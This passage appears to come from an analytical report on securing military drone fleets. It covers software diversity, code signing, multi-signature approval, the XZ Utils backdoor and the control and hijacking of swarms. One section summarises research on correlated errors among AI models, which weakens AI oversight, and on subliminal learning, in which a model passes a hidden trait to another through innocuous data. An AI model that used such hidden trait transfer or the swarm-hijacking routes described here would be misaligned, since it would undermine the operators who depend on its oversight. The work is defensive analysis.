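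If each of two units has a probability *Q* of 0.01 of failing on a given day and their failures are independent (*β* = 0), both fail with probability 0.0001. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause (*β* = 0.1), that probability is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011, which is eleven times as high.

| Software in the fleet | Chance that every drone fails that day | Chance that at least some fail |
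|---|---|---|
| One product | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two products, independent | 0.0001 | 0.020 |
| Two products, 10% shared cause | 0.0011 | 0.019 |
| Three products, independent | 0.000001 | 0.030 |
| Three products, 10% shared cause | 0.0010 | 0.028 |

Even with the shared cause, a second product makes a total failure about nine times less likely. A third adds almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from what the three share. This suggests that an army gains more from two products that both fly in large numbers than from six under contract, and that after the second, it should spend its money finding and removing the shared parts.

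Software variety doesn't reduce the average loss. In the fleet with 6,000 drones from vendor A and 4,000 from vendor B, about 100 drones a day fail on average, the same as if all 10,000 ran one product. Variety replaces rare failures of the whole fleet with more frequent failures of part of it, which is better for a commander who can fight with 4,000 drones but not with none.

The model is also seriously limited because it describes only accidents, with *β* as the share that strike both products. An attacker will look for the shared part on purpose. The video library that vendors A and B share may cause only one in a thousand accidental failures and still be the best place for an intruder to start.

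### The cost of variety

Using a single product has security advantages that its critics usually understate. Three programs contain more code than one, and so more flaws. An attacker who only needs to break into any one of them, perhaps to read an army's messages, can choose the least secure. The army's reviewers also have to split their time, so each program gets a third of the attention.

Repairs also take longer when a fleet runs several products. Suppose a flaw turns up in a library that all the products use, and the army can test and approve one repaired package a week. If all 10,000 drones run a single product, they wait one week. If they are split equally among three products, a third of the fleet waits one week, a third two and a third three, which doubles the average exposure. An attacker who learns of the flaw from the first repair could use it against the unrepaired drones for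 up to two more weeks.

Combining software from different companies also adds connections that a boat running only its maker's software would not have, and these connections can fail. In July 2025, during another Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled and a second, from a different maker, ran into it and vaulted over its deck. In a Reuters account carried by TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, a person with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software.

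A common program reduces the number of connections engineers must build. Linking 20 companies' sensors and interceptors directly to one another would take 190 connections, but linking each company's equipment to a shared program takes only 20. At an exercise in Arizona in September 2026, at least 20 vendors sent their radar tracks and targeting data into Lattice in this way, according to *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026). An official there hoped that shared software would let units buy any counter-drone system and plug it in. However, a fault in the shared program affects every system connected to it.

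Designers can get much of the same convenience from a common standard, such as A-GRA, that several different programs implement. There is also fairly good evidence that different programs have different security flaws. Garcia, Bessani, Gashi and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Operating System Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, examined 18 years of published vulnerabilities in 11 operating systems and found that several combinations had few in common. Their data cover only reported flaws, and operating systems have had decades to diverge. Two drone programs that use the same free libraries would probably share more flaws.

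On balance, the slower repairs look worth accepting for software that selects targets or controls whose orders the weapons obey, because a fleet-wide fault there would be hardest to survive. They are harder to justify for a battery monitor. An army with few good engineers may also be safer with one well-maintained product than with two neglected ones.

### Correlated errors in AI models

Two vendors that work separately can still depend on AI models that make the same mistakes, whether those models recognise targets or help write the code.

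Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 AI language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models choosing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed. Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that adjusts for each model's accuracy.

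This is worse than the table assumes, since buyers choose the most accurate models. But the questions in these studies resemble exam questions, and recognising tanks is a different task. *Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), an older study, found a similar pattern in image recognition. Networks with quite different designs made mistakes on the same pictures far more often than chance would predict, while people's mistakes matched the networks' only slightly more often than chance. A human checking targets may therefore add more variety than a second network would, if the human has time to look.

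Models built from the same base model can also pass traits to each other through data that shows no visible sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained only on those numbers then named owls as its favourite animal much more often. The effect disappeared when the two models did not start from the same or a closely matched base model. Two drone vendors that adapt the same freely available model could share a hidden trait in this way, even if their own code had nothing in common.

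An army can measure some of this overlap in failures before it signs a contract. Suppose it tests two vendors' recognition software on the same 10,000 images, each showing one target, and each program misses 100 targets. If the misses were independent, both programs would be expected to miss the same target about once. If they miss 40 of the same targets, using both products protects the fleet far less than it would if their failures were independent. The images need to include conditions that enemies create on purpose, such as tanks with metal sheds welded on top, because two programs can miss different targets in ordinary pictures and still miss the same ones under those conditions.

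## Who must approve military software before it runs

Testing and variety limit the harm bad software can do to a fleet, but someone still has to decide which software the drones may run. An official approves the software on a form, but the drone relies on a cryptographic check and will run anything that passes. Armies can make the check harder to defeat by requiring several people to approve each version, which takes some time.

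### From a key in the chip to the mission software

Code signing attaches a cryptographic signature to a piece of software, showing which key approved it and that it has not changed since. The signer runs the software through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of digits and gives a completely different string if even one character changes. The signer then combines this hash with a private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot make a new one. A drone needs only the public key, so an enemy who takes apart a captured drone finds no key for signing software for the others.

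The drone also needs to know which public key to trust. The root of trust is the key or hardware that a vehicle accepts without further proof and uses to check everything else. In a typical design, the factory burns the public key (or its hash) into a chip, along with a small starting program that nobody can change afterwards. Each time the drone powers up, it goes through a process called secure boot:

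1. The fixed program checks the signature on the bootloader, a short program that starts everything else, against the key in the chip.
2. The bootloader checks the operating system and then starts it.
3. The operating system checks the flight control and autonomy software.
4. The autonomy software checks the files it needs for the mission, such as maps, recognition models and forbidden areas.

If a check fails, the drone refuses to run that part or goes back to an older copy that passes. An error in an early step undermines all the later ones. Designers can easily leave out the last step because a settings file does not look like software.

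Many drones have separate computers for flight control and for the mission, and each needs its own checks. Han reports in *Employing automotive security to improve the security of unmanned aerial vehicles* that car engineers generally agree that software alone cannot protect a vehicle's cryptographic keys and that the root of trust has to be protected hardware. Han recommends such hardware for both of a drone's main computers, and simpler versions for motors and sensors that are less exposed. Engineers also have to close the test connections on the chips, because an attacker who captures a drone could otherwise use them to bypass the checks.

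Whoever chose the key burned into a drone's chip can decide what software the drone runs for its entire service life. If the manufacturer used its own key, the army cannot install software that the manufacturer has not signed, and a government that can compel the manufacturer could get its own software onto the fleet. The choice of key also affects competition, because an air force can replace a poor software supplier only if its aircraft will accept the new supplier's code.

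A stolen root key is hard to replace, because a chip that stops an intruder from changing the key stops the owner too. In 2023 criminals published files stolen from the computer maker MSI. The security company Binarly reported that the files included private keys for a hardware boot check on 116 MSI products. The chips in machines already sold could not take a new key. A drone factory can prepare by burning several public keys into each chip, so that the army can retire one and keep using the rest.

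### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature on a software package proves that someone able to use a particular key approved exactly those bytes, but not that the software is safe. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 meeting of officials from six US agencies. Participants made a similar point about companies that vouch for how they build their software, saying that a clean kitchen can still make dangerous food.

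A signature also does not prove that the approver knew what was in the package. An honest official can unknowingly sign a package that was corrupted earlier, as happened at SolarWinds. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes a similar case from early 2026 involving LiteLLM, a software library for AI applications. Attackers got into LiteLLM's automated build system and published a version that stole passwords and keys.

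The signature also cannot show who was using the key. The makers of Stuxnet signed files with stolen keys, and in 2022 thieves took two signing certificates from the chip maker Nvidia. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, and malware carrying Nvidia's signature soon appeared. A drone out of contact for weeks would likewise keep trusting a key after the army had cancelled it.

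### Three signatures out of five

Multi-party authorization requires several separate parties to approve an action. Its best-known form is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, under which nobody may be alone with a weapon. Two officers must also turn their keys together to launch a Minuteman missile. For software, an army can program its drones to accept a package only if it is signed with at least *k* of *n* listed keys.

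Suppose five people hold keys, three must sign, and an attacker compromises each key independently with probability 0.05. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the chance that the attacker controls exactly three keys is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.00113. Adding the chances of four and five gives about 0.0012, or 0.12 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single signer.

The rule also affects how quickly a good update can go out. The last column of the table assumes that the army has a 0.8 probability of reaching each signer within an hour, again independently.

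| Signatures needed | Chance of a bad release | Chance of reaching enough signers within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the only signer | 5% | 80% |
| Any one of five | 23% | More than 99.9% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 94% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 74% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 33% |

Requiring three of five signers does better than a single signer in both columns, since the army can still approve software without two of them. The rule in the second row is the worst for security, and many organisations adopt it without noticing when they give several administrators the same powers.

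These figures depend heavily on the signers being compromised independently. Suppose three of the five use the same AI program to review the code and sign whatever it approves. If the attacker has a 5 percent chance of compromising that program, the chance of a bad release is about 5.1 percent, slightly higher because the attacker might also compromise three of the people directly. If only two of the five rely on the program, the chance is about 0.8 percent. If three rely on it but the rule requires four signatures, it is about 0.5 percent. The rule therefore has to require more signatures than there are signers in the largest group that one cause could compromise. Signers also share other weaknesses, such as an office network or a commander who can order all five to sign.

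The drone itself should count the approvers' signatures on an update. If a server collects the approvals and then signs with one key, an intruder who controls the server can sign software that no one approved.

Armies can also divide the work by role. A builder signs that the package came from a specific version of the source code, a tester signs that it passed specific tests, and a release officer signs which vehicles should receive it. This keeps three people from relying on the same report and repeating its mistake. But if an intruder slips hidden code past the builder and the tests do not trigger it, the tester and the release officer can do their jobs honestly and still approve the package.

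### How The Update Framework and Uptane divide the keys

The Update Framework gives different keys different powers, so that stealing one does limited harm. Its *Roles and metadata* lists four required roles, each with its own keys and minimum number of signatures.

| Role | What its holders sign | What a thief could do with this role's keys alone |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role, and how many must sign | Take over every other role |
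| Targets | The list of approved packages, with their sizes and hashes | Approve a malicious package, but not publish it as current |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all the current lists | Very little |
| Timestamp | A frequent statement of which snapshot is the latest | Hold back updates until older signatures expire |

An automated server signs the timestamp many times a day, so its key has to be online. The Update Framework specification forbids online keys for any role that devices ultimately trust to approve what they install. Adding more online keys would not help because, as Uptane's deployment guidance explains, an attacker who breaks into the server can use every key on it.

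The root keys matter most. The Update Framework specification calls safe recovery after the theft of enough root keys "nearly impossible", because the owner has to assume the attacker has already taken over the devices. For a group of eight administrators, Uptane's guidance suggests requiring at least five signatures to change the root list. If an attacker has an independent 5 percent chance of compromising each administrator, the chance of compromising five or more is about 0.0015 percent.

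Uptane adapts this scheme to cars by adding a second set of servers. People run the Image repository, which holds all approved software, and sign its contents with offline keys, perhaps every two weeks or month. Automated programs run the Director repository, which keeps an inventory of the vehicles and decides which package each one should install. In the standard arrangement, a vehicle's main computer accepts a package only if both repositories have signed for it. Uptane aims to force an attacker to compromise at least two parts of the system before vehicles install his software.

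In the fleet of 10,000 drones, an intruder who captured only the Director could choose among packages the army had already approved, but could not add malicious software. He might send some drones incompatible packages, which could ground them. Release counters, which rise with each important version, stop him from sending an old package with a known flaw.

The army could also give vendor A a key that is valid only for vendor A's packages. The Update Framework calls this partial delegation. Someone who stole that key and anything else needed to deliver a package could reprogram vendor A's 6,000 drones but not vendor B's 4,000. Uptane's guidance recommends requiring more signatures for a supplier whose keys could affect more units.

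Uptane's standard mentions military ground vehicles and autonomous aircraft as possible uses, and Han describes a proposal to adapt the design to drones and swarms. Two of Uptane's assumptions would be hard to meet in a war. Vehicles need a trustworthy clock to tell when a signature has expired, but a drone that takes the time from satellites can receive a false time along with a false position. Carmakers should also bring vehicles in for a manual update after a serious theft of keys, because they can't be sure who controls the remote update channel, and an army would have to do the same with drones spread along a front.

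### Rebuilding the program from its source

Uptane does not protect against malicious code that gets into a package before signing, but reproducible builds address part of this gap. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the finished program. Any number of teams with vendor A's source code can then rebuild its program and compare the result with the vendor's copy. A mismatch may mean tampering, but the cause is often harmless, such as a build tool that writes the current date into the file.

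The method works on a large scale. Debian, a free version of Linux with tens of thousands of software packages, tightened its rules in May 2026. New packages that others cannot reproduce no longer enter the version being prepared for release, and neither do updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible (Debian, *bits from the release team*, 2026). In a follow-up message, *Re: bits from the release team* (2026), Gevers allows exceptions on request but hopes their number will fall.

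An army would need the vendor's source code and build instructions to do this, and vendors may refuse. Some participants at the agencies' meeting that Hamer and colleagues describe had trouble getting even a full list of components from suppliers. Another participant had obtained uncompiled code, tested it and produced a list from that. An army has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract.

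AI models are an exception, which matters for drones that recognise targets. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that training a model twice with the same data and procedure does not produce identical models, because graphics processors schedule and round their calculations slightly differently each time. A second team therefore cannot detect a tampered model by training its own and comparing hashes. They suggest checking the repeatable steps, such as preparing the data and converting the model to its final format, in the usual way and concentrating on controlling the training step. An army could reproduce a drone's navigation code exactly and still have to trust whoever trained its target recognition model.

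### The XZ Utils backdoor

Reproducible builds also do not protect against malicious code in the source. In the XZ Utils attack, the attacker hid part of the malicious code in the public source and part in the release package, and had permission to publish both.

One volunteer had maintained XZ Utils, a free program for compressing data, since 2009. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) reconstructed the attack on it from more than 1,000 code changes and 300 mailing-list messages. In October 2021, someone using an apparently false identity began sending in useful improvements. In 2022, other accounts, probably invented for the purpose, pressured the maintainer on the mailing list. The newcomer gained permission to change the code that year and by 2023 was doing most of the maintenance.

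Early in 2024 the attacker hid malicious code inside files that looked like test data. The instructions for extracting it were missing from the public source and appeared only in the package that the attacker prepared for each release. On some Linux systems, the code got into the program that handles remote logins and let anyone with the attacker's private key log in without a password or run commands. The release carried a valid signature from an actual maintainer.

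*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils. A Microsoft developer found a backdoor in XZ Utils on 28 March 2024 because remote logins were using an unusual amount of processing power. By then the backdoor had reached some test versions of Linux but few systems in normal use. Przymus and Durieux credit the discovery partly to luck.

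Comparing the release with the public source would have revealed the extra instructions. But release packages for such programs normally differ from the source in harmless ways, so the difference alone would not have alarmed anyone. Debian's rule might not have caught them either, because two teams that start from the same corrupted package will get the same result.

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* recommends having several people review each change and keeping public logs of every signature. Review by several people would have made the attack harder. The logs would have helped less, because they would have shown an expected release published by the expected person. Reviewers also struggle to recognise malice, because an intentional flaw and an honest bug can look the same, as participants observed at a meeting of software companies described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03*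 (2025). A participant at the agencies' meeting suggested that a saboteur would do best to copy a well-known programming mistake and call it an accident.

The attack also shows a risk of relying on the number of signatures, because one attacker with several false identities could hold several keys. This would be harder inside a military organisation, which checks who its people are, but military drones also contain free software libraries written by strangers.

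### What American rules require

The published American rules cover who approves a weapon in much more detail than what the weapon itself checks before running software. The Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires three senior officials to approve certain kinds of weapon before formal development and again before use. This multi-party authorization applies to the weapon as a whole. Later software changes need new testing, and a substantial change to the weapon's algorithms or targets needs another review, but an ordinary update doesn't go back to the three officials.

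Besides the authorization to operate and the human review of AI-generated code, the Pentagon draws its technical protections from a catalogue of controls published by NIST, the US standards agency. The catalogue's baseline for high-impact systems includes cryptographic checks on software before installation. The catalogue also describes a rule that two people must approve a change, but none of its three standard baselines includes that rule, so it applies only if somebody decides to add it.

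The rules for companies that sell ordinary software to the US government have become weaker. Hamer and colleagues recount that an executive order in 2021 led to a form on which company heads declare that they follow secure practices. In January 2025 another order required evidence that computers could check, but a third order withdrew that requirement a few months later. In January 2026 the White House budget office let each agency decide whether to require the form. Weapons come under separate rules for national security systems.

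Published rules do not appear to specify how many people must sign a drone's software, whether the government or the vendor holds the root key, or whether the drone itself enforces the signing requirement. Some of this may be in classified or contractual documents. An army has good reason to hide who its signers are, but publishing the number of signatures required would help an enemy little and would let legislators ask whether that number is enough.

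### Approval in wartime

The need to act quickly has put pressure on approval rules before. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that for years the US Air Force set the codes meant to lock its missiles to eight zeros so that the codes would not delay a launch. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that no Minuteman had ever used such a code. The claim remains disputed, but any unit that fears acting late more than following a false order has the incentive Blair described.

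If a force issues a new version every two weeks and five signers check it in parallel over one day, approval takes about 7 percent of the cycle. The delay matters more for an urgent fix, where Uptane's division into two repositories can help. The signers could use offline keys to approve several radio settings in advance, and an automated service could switch drones among them within minutes when the jamming changes. An intruder in that service could choose the wrong setting, but only from those already approved. For unforeseen changes, a small team could hold a key valid only for radio files.

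Commanders may also ask for an emergency key that works without the other signers. If one officer holds it and has a 5 percent chance of being compromised by an attacker, the chance of a bad release goes back up to about 5.1 percent, even though the other five signers still follow the three-signature rule. Letting any two of the five approve an emergency release instead would lower the chance to about 2.3 percent. The army could also limit emergency releases to one region and make them expire after a day.

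Tired signers can weaken the rule without anyone changing it. If all five approve every package within a minute of receiving it, whoever prepares the packages can reprogram the fleet. The army could look for this in its records by comparing how long each signer spent on a package with the size of the change.

Soldiers at the front may also want to change the software themselves. If their drones accept only centrally signed software, a unit that urgently needs a fix may look for drones without the check or for a way to switch it off. The army could instead give each unit its own signing key, which only that unit's drones accept. Someone who stole the key could then reprogram perhaps 40 drones. The army would have to load the unit's key when it issues a drone and remove it when the drone moves to another unit.

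## How orders reach a swarm, and central versus distributed control

Orders, such as an instruction to move to the next field, usually reach a drone faster than software updates do and need fewer approvals. Retasking changes a drone's orders within the limits set by its installed software, whereas reprogramming changes those limits. A rough way to tell the two apart is to erase a misbehaving drone's orders and restart it. If it then behaves normally, someone had probably retasked it; otherwise, the fault is more likely in its software.

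The distinction between retasking and reprogramming is clearest for simple drones. If a drone accepts only a list of points to fly through, a false order can send it to the wrong place and do little else. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with technology companies, wants drones to act on much richer orders. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) reports its guidance to industry, including a sample order for vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". That order contains a condition and a choice of actions, much like a short program. As a drone accepts more orders of this kind, the difference between retasking and reprogramming it shrinks, and an attacker can do more with a stolen command account.

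### Four ways to run a swarm

A swarm is a group of vehicles that coordinate with each other during a mission. The best-known classification of ways to control one comes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre's *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (2014) argued that cooperating robots would bring greater numbers, coordination and speed to the battlefield. A follow-up article, *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), arranges four models of control from most to least centralized. Suppose 100 drones go out to attack 20 vehicles.

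Under centralized control, every drone in a swarm of 100 reports what it sees to one planner, which assigns each drone a target. The planner can find a good plan quickly, but it needs enough bandwidth to exchange messages with all of them. Under hierarchical control, the same swarm might be divided into ten squads of ten. A higher controller assigns each squad two target vehicles, and the squad's leader divides them among its drones.

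In coordination by consensus, the drones have no leader. They vote, or they hold an auction in which each drone might bid the time it would need to reach a vehicle, and the fastest wins. Consensus takes less bandwidth than central planning. In emergent coordination, each drone follows simple rules and reacts to the others, as birds in a flock do. One rule might be to attack the nearest vehicle that fewer than five other drones are approaching. The drones need no radio for this if they can see each other, but the group may take several attempts to find a good solution.

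| Model | If the enemy destroys a node | If an intruder captures a node |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized | Without the planner, no drone gets a new target | The planner gives the power to retask all 100 |
| Hierarchical | Without a squad leader, ten drones wait for a replacement | A squad leader gives ten, and the top controller gives all 100 |
| Consensus | The others repeat the auction | One drone can win a target with a false bid and never attack it |
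| Emergent | The others hardly notice | One drone can mislead the few that react to it |

The damage in the third row depends on whether the software limits each drone to one target at a time. If it does, a false bidder spoils one of the 20 attacks, but otherwise it could win all of them.

Scharre concludes that a swarm with no central controller "cannot be crippled or hijacked in toto", although parts of it could be. This is a fair claim about an intruder who captures a few drones. But someone has to give even an emergent swarm its rules and mission, and Scharre lists ways for a person to steer one, such as changing the drones' goals or marking places on a virtual map as attractive or repellent. An intruder who could send those changes would redirect all 100 drones without capturing any. In a separate War on the Rocks article, Scharre accepts that cyber attacks can target whole swarms.

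His historical example shows the same gap. On D-Day the airborne landings scattered Allied paratroopers across Normandy, which wrecked the detailed plans but left the Germans facing small groups everywhere. These groups could work without a headquarters because each soldier knew the general aim. Each soldier could also refuse an order that made no sense, and different soldiers would have judged the same order differently, whereas a hundred copies of one program will generally all accept it or all reject it.

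Scharre thinks the best swarm would change its control model with the circumstances, using a central planner while bandwidth lasts and deciding locally when it runs out. That is sensible for fighting, but it leaves the swarm as exposed to compromise as the most centralized model it will accept, because an intruder can use the central planner whenever the rightful commander could.

A small American experiment called Swarm Forge combined several levels of control. On 8 January 2026, one drone led three attack drones that struck three simulated tanks at almost the same time. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the lead drone identifies what to hit. Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a human operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI. If the narrator is right, whoever captured the lead drone could choose targets for the other three. Under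 Auterion's account, that would depend on whether the followers can check a target against the operator's order.

### How many captured drones a swarm can tolerate

Agreement among drones is harder when some of them may send false messages. Suppose drone A finds a vehicle and tells drones B and C whether to attack it, but one of the three may have been captured. B and C compare messages to check that A told them the same thing. B received "attack" from A, but C reports receiving "wait". Either A is captured and sent two different messages, or C is captured and is misreporting. B's software can't distinguish these cases because B receives the same messages in both. If C is captured, B should attack, as A instructed, so B will also attack if A is captured. But in that case C really did receive "wait" and will wait by the same reasoning, so B and C will act differently.

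A fourth drone solves the problem. If D also passes on what A told it, then B, C and D can each take the majority of three reports, and one captured drone cannot make the others disagree. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that a group of *n* members can tolerate *f* dishonest ones only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1. A swarm of 100 drones can therefore tolerate at most 33. In 1982 they retold the problem as one of Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger, and reaching agreement despite dishonest members has been called Byzantine agreement ever since.

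Signatures remove the one-third limit if every message arrives within a known time, because B could show C exactly what A had signed. Jamming removes that guarantee. The limit then returns even with signatures, because a drone that stays silent on purpose looks the same as one whose radio is jammed.

If up to 33 drones in a swarm of 100 may be captured and never answer, the swarm cannot wait for more than 67 answers. Any two groups of 67 drones have at least 34 members in common. At least one of those is honest and will back only one of two contradictory plans, so the two groups cannot adopt both. With 34 captured drones, the swarm could wait for only 66 answers. Two groups of 66 might share only 32 members, all of them captured, and could then adopt contradictory plans.

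A limit of 33 compromised drones out of 100 is ample against an enemy who captures them one at a time. If each drone had an independent 5 percent chance of being under enemy control, the chance of 34 or more being compromised would be far below one in a billion. But if all 100 run the same autonomy software and the enemy has a 5 percent chance of corrupting it, there is a 5 percent chance that *f* is 100. Voting then gives no protection, because no uncompromised drones remain.

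A mixture of software helps only if every product stays under the limit. In a swarm with 60 drones from vendor A and 40 from vendor B, corrupting either vendor's software is enough to break the agreement. With three vendors supplying 34, 33 and 33 drones, one is still over the limit by a single drone. Four vendors with 25 drones each would be safe against the loss of any one. A third product does little to prevent a total accidental failure, so an army would buy the third and fourth mainly to protect the vote. Few armies will think that worth the money for a cheap swarm, and a library shared by all four products would remove the protection anyway.

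Agreement among the drones also doesn't show that an order is legitimate. Suppose an intruder uses a stolen command account to order all 100 drones to attack a friendly column. Every drone is honest, *f* is zero, and the protocol works correctly. The drones agree on the order, divide up the column and attack it. A swarm can therefore have distributed control, in which many vehicles decide how to carry out a mission, without distributed authority, in which several people must agree on what the mission is. To distribute authority, the army would have to program each drone to accept certain orders only with approval from, say, two commanders in different headquarters.

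### One operator for many machines

Ukrainian units mostly fly one drone per operator. American commanders cannot spare that many troops, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*. The article also describes earlier American trials as limited. One Navy event used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres, and another relied on choreographed flying.

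The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is the Pentagon's attempt to let one person direct a group of drones, boats and ground vehicles from different makers. The software turns spoken, written or touch commands into instructions for each vehicle, in practice by using AI to interpret them. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) opened the competition on 13 January, with up to $100 million in awards. Companies that fail any of a series of increasingly difficult tests, called sprints, are eliminated.

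The Pentagon announced on 19 November that the program had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who helps run the Pentagon's drone effort, saying the software places "the operator at the center of autonomous operations". ExecutiveGov reports that the department will publish results after the competition ends, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well any entry works.

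Companies outside the announcement claim to do this already. Swarm Aero (2026) reports that at a Navy exercise in Florida one operator used its software to command seven kinds of vehicle, and that all three live shots hit. It also says an operator needs only a few hours with the software. These are a seller's claims about its own product, and three shots are too few to show accuracy, since a weapon that hits half the time would hit with all three in one trial out of eight.

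The more drones each operator controls, the more an intruder can take over with one operator's login. If 10,000 drones have a pilot each, an intruder who wants 2,500 of them needs 2,500 logins. If 200 operators direct 50 drones each, 50 logins are enough. A War on the Rocks commentary argues that a force has a single point of failure when one person directs many drones or when followers depend on a lead drone. It favors true swarming, in which the vehicles organize themselves. Swarming protects against the loss of an operator, but it gives much less protection against an intruder with the operator's login, because one login can still direct many drones.

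The number of vehicles an intruder could reach through the Orchestrator depends on whether units share a server as well as an interface. If every unit ran its own copy on a laptop and could task only its own drones, an intruder in one laptop would reach perhaps 50 vehicles. If units instead logged in to one central service, whoever controlled that service might reach every vehicle connected to it. The guidance to industry requires software that works when links come and go, and adds that it "may also eventually need" to run without the cloud. The word "eventually" suggests that early versions could depend on a central service, although the Pentagon has not published the design.

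The same guidance calls for a realistic display of which vehicles are in contact and what they are doing on their own, so that operators do not believe they have control when they have lost it. This requirement is useful for accidental failures, but an intruder inside the command software could also control the display, as the makers of Stuxnet did at Natanz.

### What the new command would unify

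On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, the four-star headquarters due by October 2027. The last new command of this rank was Space Command in 2019, and the United States now has 11, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The documents so far describe a command closer to a supplier of drones than a direct controller of them. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the approved mission, which is mostly about working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed weapons. *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (Ryan, 2026) summarizes the founding memorandum, under which the command will support the existing regional headquarters, such as Central Command and the one for the Pacific.

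Procurement is furthest along. The office Hegseth created for uncrewed systems is already "the single joint integrator" for such programmes, in the Department of War's words. It now leads Project Agincourt, the team building the new command. The command is to have its own staff, budget and power to buy.

The next steps involve doctrine and careers, with new job categories for robotics specialists in every service. The Orchestrator would supply the common interface, but the Defense Innovation Unit expects to make several awards, so units might get more than one product.

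On paper, command in battle remains with the regional headquarters, but Hegseth's words suggest that the new command could take over some of that role. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes his promise to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and describes the powers he wants for the command as "service-like". Hegseth may mean only that engineers and soldiers should learn from each other quickly. Congress has to pass a law to establish the command, but the memo of 30 November notes that without one the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Much of the reorganization could therefore go ahead without legislators deciding how much authority one headquarters should have.

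None of this settles who will have technical control. The Pentagon has not said publicly who will administer operators' accounts, whether one administrator could create accounts for every region, or whether a vehicle will take orders from more than one copy of the Orchestrator. It also has not said whether the new command, as the buyer, will run the update service. If it did, a headquarters with no right to order a strike could still reprogram the drones that carry one out, and the legal limits on its authority would depend on its own staff obeying them.

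### The message from the dock

On 23 June 2025 a drone boat under tow capsized its support boat in a Californian harbour and threw the captain into the water. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the drone boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

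According to a passage from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), reprinted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), someone on the dock mistakenly sent the boat a message that released a safety lock. The lock was supposed to keep the boat out of autonomous mode until it was well out to sea. The boat's software, made by L3Harris, had a rule to stay 80 metres from every other object, but the boat was still tied to the towboat. In an incident that lasted three minutes, the boat sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side until the towboat capsized, then headed back towards it for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain put his own vessel in the way, and a third pulled the man out of the water.

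L3Harris told Manson that the operator did not work for the company. Reuters reported in August that the Defense Innovation Unit had indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million after the two drone boats collided that July. Manson's account is consistent with the Navy's statement and adds the detail missing from that statement.

One message gave the boat a permission, and its installed software then made it speed up. Nobody had changed its code or ordered it to go faster. The 80-metre rule was a safety limit that was reasonable in open water, but it became dangerous because its designers had apparently not allowed for a rope. The towboat's captain could not take control of the boat that was pulling his over.

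The program then fitted drone boats with a physical button to block such accidental commands, and made the boats display their mode prominently. Because someone has to press the button on each boat, one mistaken or malicious message can't unlock every boat that receives it. This helps while boats are in harbour, under tow or in storage, but once a crew has pressed the button and sent a boat out, the button no longer stops an intruder.

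### Limits that the vehicle enforces

A vehicle can also store its own limits and refuse any order that breaks them. The most common is a geographic limit, which bars the drone from leaving a set area or from attacking outside it. The Orchestrator's requirements include constraints of this general kind, and NextGen Defense reports that swarms must operate within limits that the human operator sets. Such limits protect against a misunderstanding between the operator and the machines, but not against a thief with the operator's account, who can change them.

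Where a limit is enforced matters as much as what it forbids. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes an orchestrator from the company Scout AI that runs in the command software and enforces timing, priorities and operational authorities for the whole fleet. The alternatives enforce limits on the vehicle itself.

| Where the limit sits | Intruder in the command software | Intruder who can change the autonomy software |
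|---|---|---|
| Command software | Can remove it | Can bypass it |
| Autonomy software | Stopped, unless orders can change the limit | Can remove it |
| Separate flight controller with its own signing key | Stopped, on the same condition | Stopped |
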